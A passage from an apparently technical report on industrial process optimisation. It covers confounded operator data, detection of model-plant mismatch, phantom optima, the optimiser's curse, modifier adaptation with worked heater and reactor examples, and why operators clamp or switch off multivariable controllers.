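The last factor causes the problem because it depends on what the expert chose to do. In the pump data, only 20 of the 820 full-speed hours were noisy, so the model gives cavitation a weight of 2.4% at full speed, although it occurs 20% of the time. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos propose correcting the estimated outcomes with proxies, which are recorded quantities that reflect the hidden condition. For the pump, these might be vibration or motor current. Their method needs sufficiently informative proxies, and recording the noise directly would be simpler where the plant can do so.

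Even with the noise recorded, the example has gaps. Nobody slowed the pump in a quiet hour, so the data cannot show what that would do. The 10% figure comes from only two trips. If slowing made no difference, two or more of the 11 noisy-hour trips would still fall in those 20 hours by chance about 30% of the time. The operators may also have left the pump at full speed when the cavitation sounded mild, in which case slowing helps more than the table suggests.

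Manufacturers face a similar problem when deciding whether to repair a faulty batch. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper, points out that batches with severe defects probably go to repair more often, which makes repair look less effective than it is. Adjusting for the recorded defects may not remove this bias, because the records may cover only part of a batch's condition.

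The same thing happens with continuous adjustments. Suppose that one more tonne of steam an hour raises a column's temperature by 2 °C. Cold feed would lower the temperature by 4 °C, but the operator adds 1.6 tonnes of steam an hour, which offsets 3.2 °C of the drop. The record shows more steam and a temperature 0.8 °C lower. If this keeps happening and nobody records the feed temperature, the fitted gain will be −0.5 °C per tonne, which has the wrong sign. If the operator corrected perfectly, the temperature would not change and steam would seem to have no effect.

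Control loops can also hide causes in this way. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) simulates batch plants in which the true causes of product quality are known. When a loop holds a temperature steady, the temperature still affects quality but varies too little for the effect to show clearly. Ziletti tested eight methods of finding the causes, and all did worse as such difficulties combined. Training on a simulation avoids this bias because no simulated operator is reacting to a noise, but it introduces the simulation's errors.

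### Detecting mismatch from prediction errors

The cheapest check is to compare each prediction ŷ with the measurement y that follows:

e(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

A steady gap between the model's predictions and the plant's measurements suggests an offset in a sensor or valve. A gap that grows with the size of the controller's moves suggests that the model's gain is wrong, and one that opens after each move and then closes suggests that its timing is wrong. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) uses the one-step-ahead prediction error as its main test of the model, partly because the software has usually calculated that prediction already. The method does not refit the model merely because the plant has left its planned path, since a passing disturbance or a valve at its limit could also explain that.

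The cause of a prediction error can also be unclear. In a power grid, predictions can be wrong because of an ordinary change in demand or because an unidentified equipment failure has changed how the grid responds. *Contingency Detection Integrated Model Predictive Control for Resilient Load Frequency Control* (2026) shows that after such a failure the error contains both effects, so the software has to separate them before it can choose the right model.

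Errors in a plant model are hard to see while the plant runs steadily. If the real gain has fallen from 2 °C per tonne of steam to 1.5, a one-tonne change in steam moves the temperature 0.5 °C less than predicted. A change of a tenth of a tonne produces an error of only 0.05 °C, which would probably be lost in the noise. Many controllers also correct their predictions to match the latest measurement. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) explains that this correction arrives late and that a value estimated at one operating point does not hold at another. The predictions may therefore look accurate until the next large setpoint change.

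The pump model would pass this test. It predicts trips in 5% of slowed hours and 1.2% of full-speed hours, and those rates hold as long as the operators keep reacting to the noise. The error appears only when people start following the model's advice.

Error-based alarms can also be late when a plant drifts gradually, according to *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026). The alternative is to monitor the data themselves for changes. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, reports that such methods can detect a change before the prediction error becomes large. However, these methods could also raise an alarm over a new feed that the model handles well.

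Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, monitor the controller's performance instead, because predictions can get worse without control getting worse. They simulated a district heating network and summarised every 12 hours in eight numbers: the mean and variance of efficiency, cost, demand and the amount by which operation exceeded its limits. They then calculated how unusual each summary z was compared with 35 days of good operation:

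T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

μ holds the averages of the eight numbers over the good period, and Σ holds their variances and how they vary together. An alarm threshold of 15.51 would flag about 5% of normal periods if the numbers followed a normal distribution, which they do only roughly.

The alarm went off in all three test cases. In the first, the water left the heating station 1 °C below the controller's setpoint. In the second, demand moved slightly outside the range of the model's training data, and in the third it moved far outside. In the first two cases, the software restored acceptable performance by making the controller more cautious and left the plant model unchanged. Only the third required a new model. A controller can therefore perform acceptably with a model that is still wrong. The method also depends on the plant having run well during the period chosen as good, since a monitor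 trained on data from a plant with a dirty heat exchanger would treat the dirt as normal.

### Autocovariance and step tests

Another approach estimates the size of the mismatch from the way the plant's deviations fade. Autocovariance measures how strongly a signal's value at one moment is related to its value a fixed time later. In a simplified loop, suppose the controller tries to remove half of any deviation at each step, using a model gain m when the real gain is K. If the disturbances at successive steps are unrelated, each deviation y is related to the next by

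y(t+1) = (1 − 0.5 K/m) y(t) + new disturbance

When the gain is correct, the autocovariance at a lag of one step is 0.5 times the variance. If the ratio in the data is 0.625, K/m must be 0.75, which would happen if the gain had fallen from 2 to 1.5. *Autocovariance-Based Plant-Model Mismatch Estimation for Linear MPC with Measurable Disturbances* (2016) extends the idea to systems with many inputs and outputs and changing setpoints, and uses least squares to find the mismatch that best fits the data.

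The method is attractive because nobody has to disturb the plant. But a ratio of 0.625 could also result from smoother disturbances with no change in the gain. The calculation also requires the controller's equations, which vendors often keep secret, according to Kono and Koizumi. The 2016 work covers linear controllers and illustrates the method with a case study, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works on a plant whose valves stick.

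Engineers can also repeat the step tests that they used to fit the model. Since they choose the moves without regard to noises or cold feed, a test breaks the link that misled the pump model. Its precision depends on how hard they push. If they switch the steam between A above and A below its usual value, the standard error of the estimated gain is roughly

σ/(A√n)

where σ is the noise in a reading and n is the number of independent readings. With noise of 0.5 °C, steps of 0.25 tonnes an hour and 100 readings, it comes to 0.2 °C per tonne, just about enough to tell a gain of 2 from 1.5. To halve it, the engineers must double the steps, and with them the swings in temperature, or take 400 readings.

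Forbes and colleagues describe a test on a catalytic reformer, a unit that makes high-octane petrol components, at a Saudi Aramco refinery. Software moved seven inputs at once for about four days, already much shorter than the original test. During a test the plant makes less consistent product, and operators have to watch the plant more closely in case it crosses a limit. Engineers then have to work out why the model has changed before they can support the new one. Boder mentions less demanding tools that repeat only part of the test when a model has drifted too far.

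A test gives no information about inputs that nobody moves, constraints that the plant does not reach, or feeds that arrive later. Some tests would also be foolish. Properly measuring the benefit of slowing the pump, for example, would require choosing at random when to slow it and when to leave it cavitating at full speed.

Kono and Koizumi tried to get similar information from ordinary setpoint changes, which may be months apart in a continuous plant. In a simulated distillation column, they changed one gain from 12.8 to 6.4. Their method estimated the new gain to within 0.1 and a 7-minute delay as 7.6 minutes. It also introduced small errors into parts of the model that had been correct, and it has not yet been tested with the valve faults and unrecorded feed changes of a real column.

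None of these checks uses operators' written records. Zong and colleagues had a language model read shift logs and maintenance records to judge what had probably changed at the settling tank, then combined its judgement with process signals and late measurements to correct the soft sensor. This reduced errors under hidden changes by about 20%, but the logs contributed very little to the improvement. With one of the seven models, the error fell from 23.0 to 18.3 with the language model's judgement and to 18.5 without it. Removing the safeguards that limited the size of the corrections had a far larger effect. It cut the error to 5.3 but worsened estimates when the change was already visible in the inputs.

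## Why optimising on a slightly wrong model misleads, and how measurements correct it

Every plant model has errors, but many of them do not mislead an optimiser. If a model overstates profit by the same amount at every valve setting, the best setting stays the same. Other errors, small enough to pass every check against the instruments, can lead a recommender to advise a setting that loses money or crosses a limit.

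### The plant's problem and the model's problem

Let u stand for the settings that the recommender can choose. The company would like to solve the plant's problem:

maximise Jₚ(u) subject to Gₚ(u) ≤ 0

Jₚ is the profit that the plant really makes once it has settled at u. Gₚ is the amount by which a constrained quantity, such as a temperature, exceeds its limit, so it must not be positive. Nobody knows these functions in full. Engineers can only measure them one setting at a time, by running the plant there. The recommender therefore solves the model's problem:

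maximise Jₘ(u, θ) subject to Gₘ(u, θ) ≤ 0

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) sets out the two problems in the same way, except that it minimises cost instead of maximising profit.

If no constraint gets in the way, the best setting is at the top of a hill, where the slope of the profit is zero. If a constraint does get in the way, the plant should run at the limit, although profit would go on rising beyond it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test that an optimum has to pass, cover both cases:

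∇J = μ∇G, with G ≤ 0, μ ≥ 0 and μG = 0

Here ∇ denotes the slopes with respect to each setting. μ is the extra profit from relaxing the limit by one unit, and it is zero unless the constraint is active, meaning the plant is running at the limit. The level of profit does not appear. To give good advice, a model needs the right slopes at the best setting and the right values for the constraints active there, but it can be wrong about much else.

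Even a small model error can mislead optimisation, as a constructed example shows. A heater warms a stream, and profit rises with the firing rate u, but the temperature must not exceed 400 °C.

plant: T = 300 + 2.0u

model: T = 310 + 1.7u

An engineer who checks the model at a firing rate of u = 30 finds a predicted temperature of 361 degrees against a real 360. At u = 40, the prediction is 378 against a real 380. Errors of 1 and 2 degrees would probably be acceptable. The optimiser then chooses the highest firing rate that keeps the predicted temperature within the 400-degree limit, which is (400 − 310)/1.7 = 52.9. The real temperature there is 405.9, and the highest rate that keeps it within the limit is 50. Because the model's slope is too low by 0.3, its error grows by 0.3 degrees with every unit of firing rate beyond the last check.

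### Good predictions and phantom optima

In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) tested how badly a model can mislead after passing validation. They simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, a raw material for paints and glues, and confirmed that its profit had a single peak. They recorded the plant's response to 200 random inputs and held back 30% of the data to check the models. The training inputs covered the same range that the optimiser would search, so the models never had to extrapolate.

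One type of model kept the known mass balances and used neural networks only for the two reaction rates. When trained on concentrations, which a real plant would normally measure, it had an error of about 2% on the held-back data, compared with about 5% for a black-box model with no built-in physics. Dake and colleagues trained twenty networks of each type from different random starting weights, and the predictions within each type were almost identical. Yet the optimisers using them arrived at many different settings, or phantom optima. In the worst cases, the settings chosen using the partly physical models lost just over 30% of the profit, and those chosen using the black-box models lost more than 50%.

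The concentrations reflect only the combined effect of the reactions over time, so networks with noticeably different reaction rates predicted nearly the same concentrations. Networks trained on the rates found the right optimum. An ordinary rate formula of the correct form, fitted to about 0.25% of the data, also found it, and lost only 1.3% of the profit even with 1% noise in the measurements. The training software also introduced error. When Dake and colleagues started it from weights that already gave the right optimum and trained on noise-free concentrations, it moved away from those weights.

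Profit at the plant's optimum was 7.4% of revenue, so a 30% loss of profit is only about 2% of revenue. With margins this thin, which are typical of bulk chemicals, a small error in predicted output can cause a large error in predicted profit. The losses are also worst cases from a simulation in which nobody corrected the model after seeing the results. The simulation compared the models with a perfect optimum, not with what operators would have achieved, so it cannot show whether a plant would do better without real-time optimisation, as Dake and colleagues conclude it might.

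They recommend that anyone selling such a model first show that it can find the known optimum of a benchmark. Evonik could similarly check COMPAS by running the slow original simulation around the settings that the fast surrogate recommends, which would expose any phantom optima the surrogate had added.

### The optimiser's curse

A model that is right on average can still overestimate profit, on average, at the settings an optimiser chooses. The optimiser picks the setting with the highest predicted profit, and a setting may rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its profit. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

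Suppose that 100 different settings would each earn exactly 100 a day. The model's predictions have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the best predicted profit will be about 105, and the plant will earn 100. With ten settings to choose from, the prediction would be about 103. In general, if Jᵢ is the true profit at setting i and eᵢ is the error,

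E[max(Jᵢ + eᵢ)] ≥ max Jᵢ

where E means the average over many sets of errors. Searching more settings therefore tends to increase the disappointment. In this example it costs nothing, because all the settings are equally good. If they differ, an optimistic error can also make the optimiser choose a worse one. The numbers exaggerate the effect for a real plant, where the model's errors at neighbouring settings are usually similar.

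When there are constraints, a model error is optimistic if it makes a forbidden setting look safe. The heater model overestimates the temperature below u = 33.3 and underestimates it above that point, and the optimiser moved into the range where the model underestimates. If the model had overestimated the temperature there, the optimiser would have stopped short of the heater's limit, which loses some profit but doesn't violate the constraint. In a plant with dozens of inputs, the optimiser can find an optimistic error in many more directions.

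The curse doesn't show up every time. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) used a neural surrogate to optimise a simulated unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide. A purity limit was active in four of the first five optimisations, and each time the plant did 0.1 to 0.85 percentage points better than predicted. After the feed changed and the surrogate was retrained on 43 samples, both purities and both recoveries at the next optimum were lower than predicted, by up to 1.9 points.

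An operator who follows several recommendations and finds each a little disappointing cannot tell from this alone whether the model is biased, because an unbiased model would produce the same experience. To find out, engineers would have to check predictions at settings the optimiser did not choose.

### Why refitting may never reach the optimum

The obvious response to a bad prediction is to refit the model's parameters to the latest measurements and optimise again, which control engineers call the two-step approach. *Model Parameterization Tailored to Real-time Optimization* (Chachuat, Srinivasan and Bonvin, 2008) says this may reach the optimum in a single round if the equations have the right form and the data are enough to determine the parameters. If the form is wrong, the paper describes the end point as "anybody's guess".

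In a hypothetical reactor, a reagent flow of u gives product worth 20u − u² a day. The reagent costs 8 per unit, so the real profit is 12u − u², which peaks at 36 when u = 6. The model estimates the product's value as θu − 0.5u². Its curve bends too gently, and engineers can adjust only θ.

Suppose the plant starts at its true optimum, where the product is worth 84. The model matches this value exactly with θ = 17, but its predicted profit is then 9u − 0.5u², which peaks at u = 9. The plant moves to 9, and its profit falls to 27. Refitting gives θ = 15.5 and a new recommendation of 7.5. The next refit gives 8.25, and further rounds converge on u = 8. There the model matches the measured output exactly and its predicted profit is at its peak, so nothing prompts another change and the plant keeps earning 32 a day instead of 36.

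Setting θ = 14 would correctly put the model's peak at u = 6. But the model would then predict product worth 66 at that point, where the plant makes 84, so an ordinary fitting procedure would not produce this value of θ. Engineers would have to decide whether they wanted this model to predict output accurately or recommend the right setting.

A model is adequate for optimisation if at least one choice of parameters gives it the same optimum as the plant. Dake and colleagues credit this condition to a 1994 article by J. F. Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor. The reactor model meets the condition at θ = 14, although refitting never produces that value. A straight-line model, θu, would not meet it because its profit, (θ − 8)u, has no peak. Its optimum would nearly always be either no reagent or as much as possible.

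*Model Adequacy for Real-Time Optimization*, a 2012 conference paper, argues that a model with the wrong structure usually has too few adjustable parameters to reach the plant's optimum. Mandur and Budman (2015), in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch*, explain that the parameters change from one setting to the next because they compensate for the model's errors. In the worst case, the model predicts a slope with the opposite sign to the real one, and the next recommendation makes things worse. The survey *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* describes model adequacy as difficult to achieve and to verify. Verifying it directly would require already knowing the plant's optimum.

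### Retraining a surrogate

A neural surrogate has no physical parameters to refit, so engineers have to retrain it on new data. Rebello and colleagues simulated a unit that uses pressure swing adsorption, in which a bed of solid material traps carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. The methane product had to be at least 90% pure. When the carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, the product's purity fell from 92.3% to about 77%. The surrogate had no input for feed composition, so it kept predicting 92.3%, and rerunning the optimisation would have returned the same setting.

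The software monitored the accumulated drop in purity and triggered retraining 21 cycles after the change. It then tried 45 settings around the current one, 43 of which gave usable results. The retrained network recommended a setting with a predicted purity of 92.2%, and the plant reached 90.3%, just inside the limit.

Collecting that data would be much harder on a real unit. Each cycle lasted about 13 minutes before the retraining, and the plant took up to 20 cycles to settle after a change in settings. At that rate, 45 trials would take about eight days, and the gas might not meet its specification during that time. Rebello and colleagues report only four cycles below the purity limit after the new setting was applied, but that count does not include the trials.

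More data can also make the advice worse. In another test, the bed gradually lost half its capacity. The monitor detected the loss while the purity was still 91.8%, about 65 cycles before it would have fallen below the limit. Rebello and colleagues then compared two ways of retraining the network. When retrained on samples from the whole range of remaining capacities, it predicted a purity of 95.4%, but the plant produced only 88.6% by the end of the decline. Capacity was not an input, so the network had learned behaviour somewhere between that of a fresher bed and an older one. When retrained only on samples from the final capacity, it predicted 93.3% and the plant reached 92.6%.

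On the held-back samples, the two networks had almost the same error in purity, 0.57 and 0.51 points. Those checks did not reveal the problem because the mixed samples had the same flaw as the network's training data. A real plant could not provide samples from its own future, so they would have to come from a simulation that already described how the bed ages.

### Modifier adaptation

Modifier adaptation leaves the model alone and corrects the optimisation problem. The idea of correcting the slope of the objective goes back to work by Roberts in the late 1970s, according to Chachuat and colleagues. With one input and one constraint, each round has four steps:

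1. Run the plant at the current setting uₖ until it settles. Measure the constraint, and estimate the real slopes of the constraint and the profit.
2. Subtract the model's values at the same setting to get three corrections, or modifiers:

 ε = Gₚ(uₖ) − Gₘ(uₖ)

 λ_G = Gₚ′(uₖ) − Gₘ′(uₖ)

 λ_J = Jₚ′(uₖ) − Jₘ′(uₖ)

3. Solve the corrected problem:

 maximise Jₘ(u) + λ_J u subject to Gₘ(u) + ε + λ_G(u − uₖ) ≤ 0

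4. Move the plant to the answer, or part of the way there, and repeat.

The simplest version uses only the offset ε, a practice that Chachuat and colleagues described in 2008 as common in industry. If the heater starts at u = 40, the plant is at 380 and the model predicts 378. Adding the offset of 2 gives a corrected model of 312 + 1.7u, which reaches 400 at u = 51.8.

| Round | Offset applied (°C) | Advised u | Real temperature (°C) |
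|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 51.8 | 403.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 399.4 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 50.1 | 400.1 |

The distance from the true optimum shrinks in each round by a factor that depends on the two slopes:

uₖ₊₁ − 50 = (1 − 2.0/1.7)(uₖ − 50) = −0.18(uₖ − 50)

The heater overshoots and then undershoots because of the minus sign. If the plant's slope were more than twice the model's, the swings would grow instead of shrinking.

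Correcting the slope as well gives λ_G = 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3. The corrected temperature is then 310 + 1.7u + 2 + 0.3(u − 40), which simplifies to 300 + 2.0u, and the advice becomes u = 50 in one step. One step is enough only because temperature changes linearly with u in both the plant and the model. If the plant's response is curved, the slope has to be estimated again after each move.

The offset alone was enough to find the heater's optimum because that optimum lies on the limit. It would not help with the reactor, where adding a constant to the profit leaves the peak at the same u. Correcting the slope moves the peak. With θ still at 17 and the plant starting at u = 9, the model's profit is flat but the real profit falls by 6 per unit of u, so λ_J = −6 and the corrected peak moves to u = 3. At 3 the two slopes are equal, so the correction is zero and the recommended u returns to 9. Without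 damping, the plant would alternate between 3 and 9 indefinitely, earning 27 at each. If the operators or the software move only halfway to the recommended value, the plant goes from 9 to 6, the true optimum, and stays there.

Correcting the constraints before the slopes usually makes sense. Chachuat and colleagues explain that an error of size δ in following an active constraint changes the profit roughly in proportion to δ, and may also violate the constraint. Near a smooth peak in profit, the loss is proportional to δ². In the reactor, a setting that is off by 0.1 reduces profit by 0.01 a day.

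Mandur and Budman point out that modifier adaptation also leaves the model's predictions biased, because it doesn't refit the model. This matters if the same model gives target paths to lower-level controllers or predicts a toxic by-product. Their method corrects the model's outputs along with its parameters, so that the model can predict well and still find the optimum.

### Noise, limits crossed on the way, and limits nobody measures

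The plant is guaranteed to end at a local optimum if the rounds converge, the constraints and slopes are known accurately, and the model curves the right way at that point. Dake and colleagues found that one of their networks had an optimum close to a saddle, where the profit curves up in one direction and down in another, and that slope corrections would not converge there. In *On the Use of Second-Order Modifiers for Real-Time Optimization*, Faulwasser and Bonvin add corrections for curvature, which make it possible to check whether the plant has reached a local optimum.

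Slopes are difficult to measure. The most direct way is a small step test, which runs the plant at two settings and divides the change in the reading by the difference between the settings. For the heater, if each reading has noise of 0.5 °C and the settings are one unit apart, the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.7 degrees per unit, more than twice the 0.3 that the correction is meant to supply. If the estimate came out at 1.3 instead of 2.0, the next advice would be u = 55.4 and the real temperature would be 410.8, worse than with no correction. A move of five units reduces the standard error to 0.14, but the plant has to run at the other setting until it settles. Each input needs its own test, and all the tests have to be repeated in the next round.

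Chachuat and colleagues call slope estimation perhaps the major bottleneck. They also cite work in which the ordinary two-step approach did better than a slope-corrected method when measurements were noisy. Marchetti's doctoral thesis, *Modifier-adaptation methodology for real-time optimization* (2009), estimates slopes from the plant's successive settings. The method calculates how large the slope error could be and chooses the next setting to keep it within bounds.

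The difficulty grows for plants that never reach a steady state. A water network or a solar plant, for example, may run best on a daily cycle. *Modifier-Adaptation for Real-Time Optimal Periodic Operation* (Mirasierra and Limon, 2023) extends the method to such cycles and tests it on a simulated system of four tanks. The corrections then cover the effect of each input, at each time step, on every later state. For a plant with four states, two inputs and 24 hourly steps, that means 2,400 slopes.

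The guarantee also applies only at convergence, and the heater reached 403.5 °C before then. In the gas-separation unit, all of the first five optima met their limits once the plant had settled, but Rebello and colleagues applied each in a single move. After the first move, the methane purity fell to 74% and stayed below 90% for three cycles, or about half an hour. Another move kept the carbon dioxide below its required purity for more than an hour.

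Whether temporarily exceeding a limit matters depends on the limit. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) note in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* that a power line can exceed its thermal limit for a while without harm, but crossing some other limits could bring down or destroy the whole system. An operator who refuses a recommendation because of what will happen during the transition may therefore be right even if the final operating point is acceptable.

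The software cannot calculate an offset for a constraint that nobody measures. Suppose the metal of the heater's tubes also has a temperature limit but no thermometer. Correcting the stream temperature will still take the heater to u = 50, even if the tubes are overheating. A faulty sensor is just as bad, because the corrections carry its error into the advice.

The fouled exchanger in the crude unit is similar, because it has not yet produced an error for the software to correct. The operator could report the restriction as a constraint, if the recommender accepts that input.

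### Smaller steps, Gaussian processes and safety margins

Limiting how far the plant can move in each round can reduce the harm from a wrong slope. If each move is at most 4 units, the offset-corrected heater goes from 40 to 44, then 48, then 50.4. Its temperature goes to 388, then 396, then 400.7 °C, so it overshoots by 0.7 degrees instead of 3.5.

A trust region is a step limit that adjusts itself. In the version that del Rio Chanona and colleagues describe, the software searches only within a certain distance of the current setting. After the move, it compares the improvement in the plant with the prediction:

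ρ = actual improvement / predicted improvement

If ρ is below 0.2, the plant goes back to its previous setting and the distance shrinks by a fifth. If ρ is above 0.8 and the plant moved the full distance, the distance grows by a fifth. Otherwise the plant stays at the new setting and the distance does not change. The plant also goes back if the move breaks a constraint that must never be broken, but only after the violation has happened.

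Del Rio Chanona and colleagues combine this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve to the model's measured errors. At each setting it gives a likely error and a standard deviation, which grows with distance from past measurements. The optimiser adds the likely error to the model's prediction. Because the curve uses all the past settings, it can correct offsets, slopes and curvature without a separate slope test in each round.

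The method can still get stuck if it tries only settings that already look best. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues therefore have the optimiser prefer settings with uncertain results that might be very good. For a cost with a predicted value of m and a standard deviation of s, one of their rules minimises

m − βs

where β sets how adventurous the search is. This favours optimistic guesses on purpose, and the plant's next measurement shows which of them were wrong. In their simulated examples, the rule helped the software find the optimum reliably, although they could not prove that it always would. To an operator, a recommendation of this sort may look odd, because part of its value is what the plant's response will reveal.

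The software can reverse the sign for constraints. If a Gaussian process predicts that the heater will reach 398 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and β is 2, the software treats the temperature as 401 °C and rejects the setting. The safety margin is widest where the plant has operated least.

Feedback optimisation takes many small steps instead of a few large ones. At each step the software uses the plant's measured output, so an offset in the model does not affect the result, but the software still needs the model's slopes, meaning how much the output changes when each input changes. Hauswirth and colleagues show that step size can also affect where the process ends up. In one of their examples, the same starting point led to either of two optima, or to no optimum at all, depending on how aggressively the controller moved. Zagorowska, Ortmann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Tuning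 of Online Feedback Optimization for Process Control Applications*, reduce the tuning to choosing how much the inputs and the objective may change between steps, which operators can do themselves. In simulations of a chemical reactor and of an oil well lifted by injected gas, this worked better than standard manual tuning.

The oldest protection is a fixed safety margin, which control engineers call a backoff. With the uncorrected model, the heater needs a margin of 5 degrees, because aiming for a predicted 395 gives a real 400. With the offset correction, starting from u = 40, a margin of 3 degrees is enough. Chachuat and colleagues also recommend margins for constraints that are hard to measure, but someone then has to choose the margin without knowing how large the error is.

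The operators who kept 1-butene purer than the customer required were holding a margin of this kind. A recommender that narrows the margin will save steam, but the product will stay within specification only if what remains covers the model's error and the ordinary variation in the feed.

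## How operators respond to a recommender they doubt

An operator who doubts a recommendation can reject it, narrow the limits within which the software may act, switch the software off, or comply anyway. The choice affects both the plant and the data engineers later use to judge or retrain the model.

### Rejecting, clamping, switching off and complying

When the recommender only advises, the crude unit stays at 24,000 barrels a day if the operator declines to run it at 25,000. If she is wrong about the exchanger, the refinery loses the profit on the extra thousand barrels. The plant also gets no measurement at 25,000 that could settle the disagreement.

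In closed-loop use, the software adjusts the process too often for anyone to approve each change. An operator can instead drop a variable, which removes it from the controller's calculation. Forbes and colleagues point out that the controller then re-optimises with the remaining variables, and that a large controller is fairly likely to move some of them unexpectedly. These moves can be correct and still make the operator suspicious, so an operator who drops one variable may go on to drop more.

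An operator can clamp a controller by leaving it on but narrowing its limits until it can change very little. Suppose a controller may set a column's steam flow anywhere from 10 to 20 tonnes an hour, and an operator who wants it near 15 enters limits of 14.8 and 15.2. The column will run much as it would under manual control. Because the flow can now move only 0.2 tonnes an hour either side of 15 instead of 5, engineers who estimate the effect of steam by switching between the two limits will get a standard error 25 times as large.

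Switching the controller off returns the unit to the operator and the ordinary control loops. This immediately stops the controller's bad moves, along with any good ones. It also makes the controller's value harder to measure. *Best practices improve control system performance*, an Oil & Gas Journal article by the technical chief of a company that sold monitoring software, suggests comparing the controlled variables with the controller in and out of service. But if operators mostly switch it off during upsets, the hours without it will look worse regardless of the controller's effect.

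An operator may also comply while believing that the advice is wrong, perhaps because refusing means having to justify it to a manager. The records then look the same as if the operator had agreed, and the engineers never learn what the operator knew. Forbes and colleagues describe an extreme form, in which operators leave all responsibility to the controller and blame it for every problem with the process. Compliance does produce a measurement at the disputed setting, but trying that setting in a hazardous plant can cause harm.

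### The optimiser with nothing left to optimise

Boder describes a refinery that called him in to look at a large optimisation scheme on its fluidised catalytic cracker, a unit that uses a powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products. The scheme had separate controllers for the reactor, the regenerator that burns carbon off the catalyst, a column that removes butane, and several other distillation columns, with an optimiser coordinating them all. The operators had switched the scheme off and left it off for quite a while.

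Boder found that nearly all of the basic controllers were at their limits and the optimiser had no degrees of freedom left. Over time, the operators had clamped most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures. They had also tightened many of the limits on controlled variables, which can include product analyses, valve positions, safety limits and the pressure differences that indicate column flooding.

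The number of degrees of freedom is roughly

F = m − c

where m is the number of manipulated variables that can still move and c is the number of controlled variables that the controller has to hold at a target or a limit. Suppose a controller has ten free manipulated variables and must hold six controlled variables. It can use the remaining four degrees of freedom to look for more profit. If operators clamp four of the manipulated variables, it can still hold the six but has nothing left to optimise. If they clamp a fifth, it can no longer hold all six, and its control gets visibly worse.

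Boder does not report why the operators entered each limit. Any of the limits may have been sensible at the time. For example, an operator might narrow a steam limit while a pump is under repair and go home before the pump is back. The next shift would see the narrow limit on the screen and have no particular reason to widen it.

Boder says, from long experience in the field rather than a count, that this is the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in petrochemical plants as well as refineries. He adds that operators sometimes cause a controller's poor performance without realising it. Oil & Gas Journal also says it is common to find limits so "pinched in" that the controller delivers little benefit.

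Engineers could use the optimiser to find the clamps that matter most. By the model's calculation, a clamp with a large multiplier μ in the KKT conditions is expensive. But if the crude-unit operator had clamped the feed to protect a fouled exchanger, her limit would rank near the top and look like a costly mistake.

### Why operators switch controllers off

Many of Boder's reasons for switch-off come down to a wrong model, a missing constraint, or correct behaviour that the operators did not understand.

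| Cause | Boder's reasons | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | The model has drifted or lacks a relationship; the process is too nonlinear for it; a soft sensor estimates product quality badly | Refit or extend the model |
| Missing constraint | The controller lacks a limit that operators watch, perhaps a new one | Add the constraint |
| Correct behaviour not understood | An operator missed the training; the controller moves a combination of variables that operators dislike | Explain and train |

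When a controller relieves a constraint with a combination of moves that operators dislike, Boder says, it may be doing the right thing, or it may need some of the operators' know-how about which variables to move first. The two cases can look the same from the control room, so someone has to investigate before deciding whether to retrain the operators or change the software.

An operator may miss the training because they were on a long break when the engineers commissioned the controller, or because they usually work outside on the unit and are covering the panel for a colleague. Boder thinks operators whose shift missed the training have a legitimate reason to switch the controller off. He recommends that an engineer sit with every operator at the panel, and that a day in a classroom with a process simulator supplement this, not replace it.

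Some of Boder's reasons do not fit the table. A controller with a good model may have the wrong tuning, or its economic objective may push the plant towards the wrong limits. If a controller is too big, operators tend to switch all of it off when one part goes wrong, without isolating the fault, so Boder favours smaller controllers or packages that divide a large one into parts. Operators will also probably switch off a controller that doesn't make their work easier, and some simply prefer to run the unit themselves.

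The paper-dryer example of Forbes and colleagues, in which the controller lets one moisture reading drift off target to bring another closer, shows how a correct move can look like a fault. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the moisture at the size press, partway along the machine, is on target, the paper at the reel at the end is 1 percentage point too wet, and the steam in the later of the two dryer sections has reached its upper limit. More steam in the earlier section would lower the size-press moisture by x points and the reel moisture by half as much. A controller that gives both errors equal weight minimises

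x² + (1 − 0.5x)²

The answer is x = 0.4. Size-press moisture, which was on target, falls to 0.4 points below it, while reel moisture improves by only half as much, from 1 point above target to 0.8.

The move is correct only for the weights the engineers chose. If over-drying at the size press does more damage than damp paper at the reel, an operator who objects may be right even though the model is perfect. With four times the weight on the size-press error, the controller would lower moisture there by only about 0.12 points. A useful explanation would therefore include which limit is active and how much each error counts, so that the operator could dispute the weights instead of the whole controller.

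### Who may change the limits

Boder describes two policies. Most plants let operators change the limits on manipulated and controlled variables, and drop and restore noncritical variables. A few plants lock some of the limits, and their operators can switch the controller on or off but change only the limits essential for operation.

Locking the limits prevents the gradual clamping that disabled the catalytic cracker's optimiser. If the operators then dislike what the controller does, they have to switch it off, which Boder argues forces the engineers to deal with the problem properly. A controller that is off is also much easier to notice than one with forty narrowed limits. The drawback, he says, is that good operators have less scope to be creative and to think about which constraints matter.

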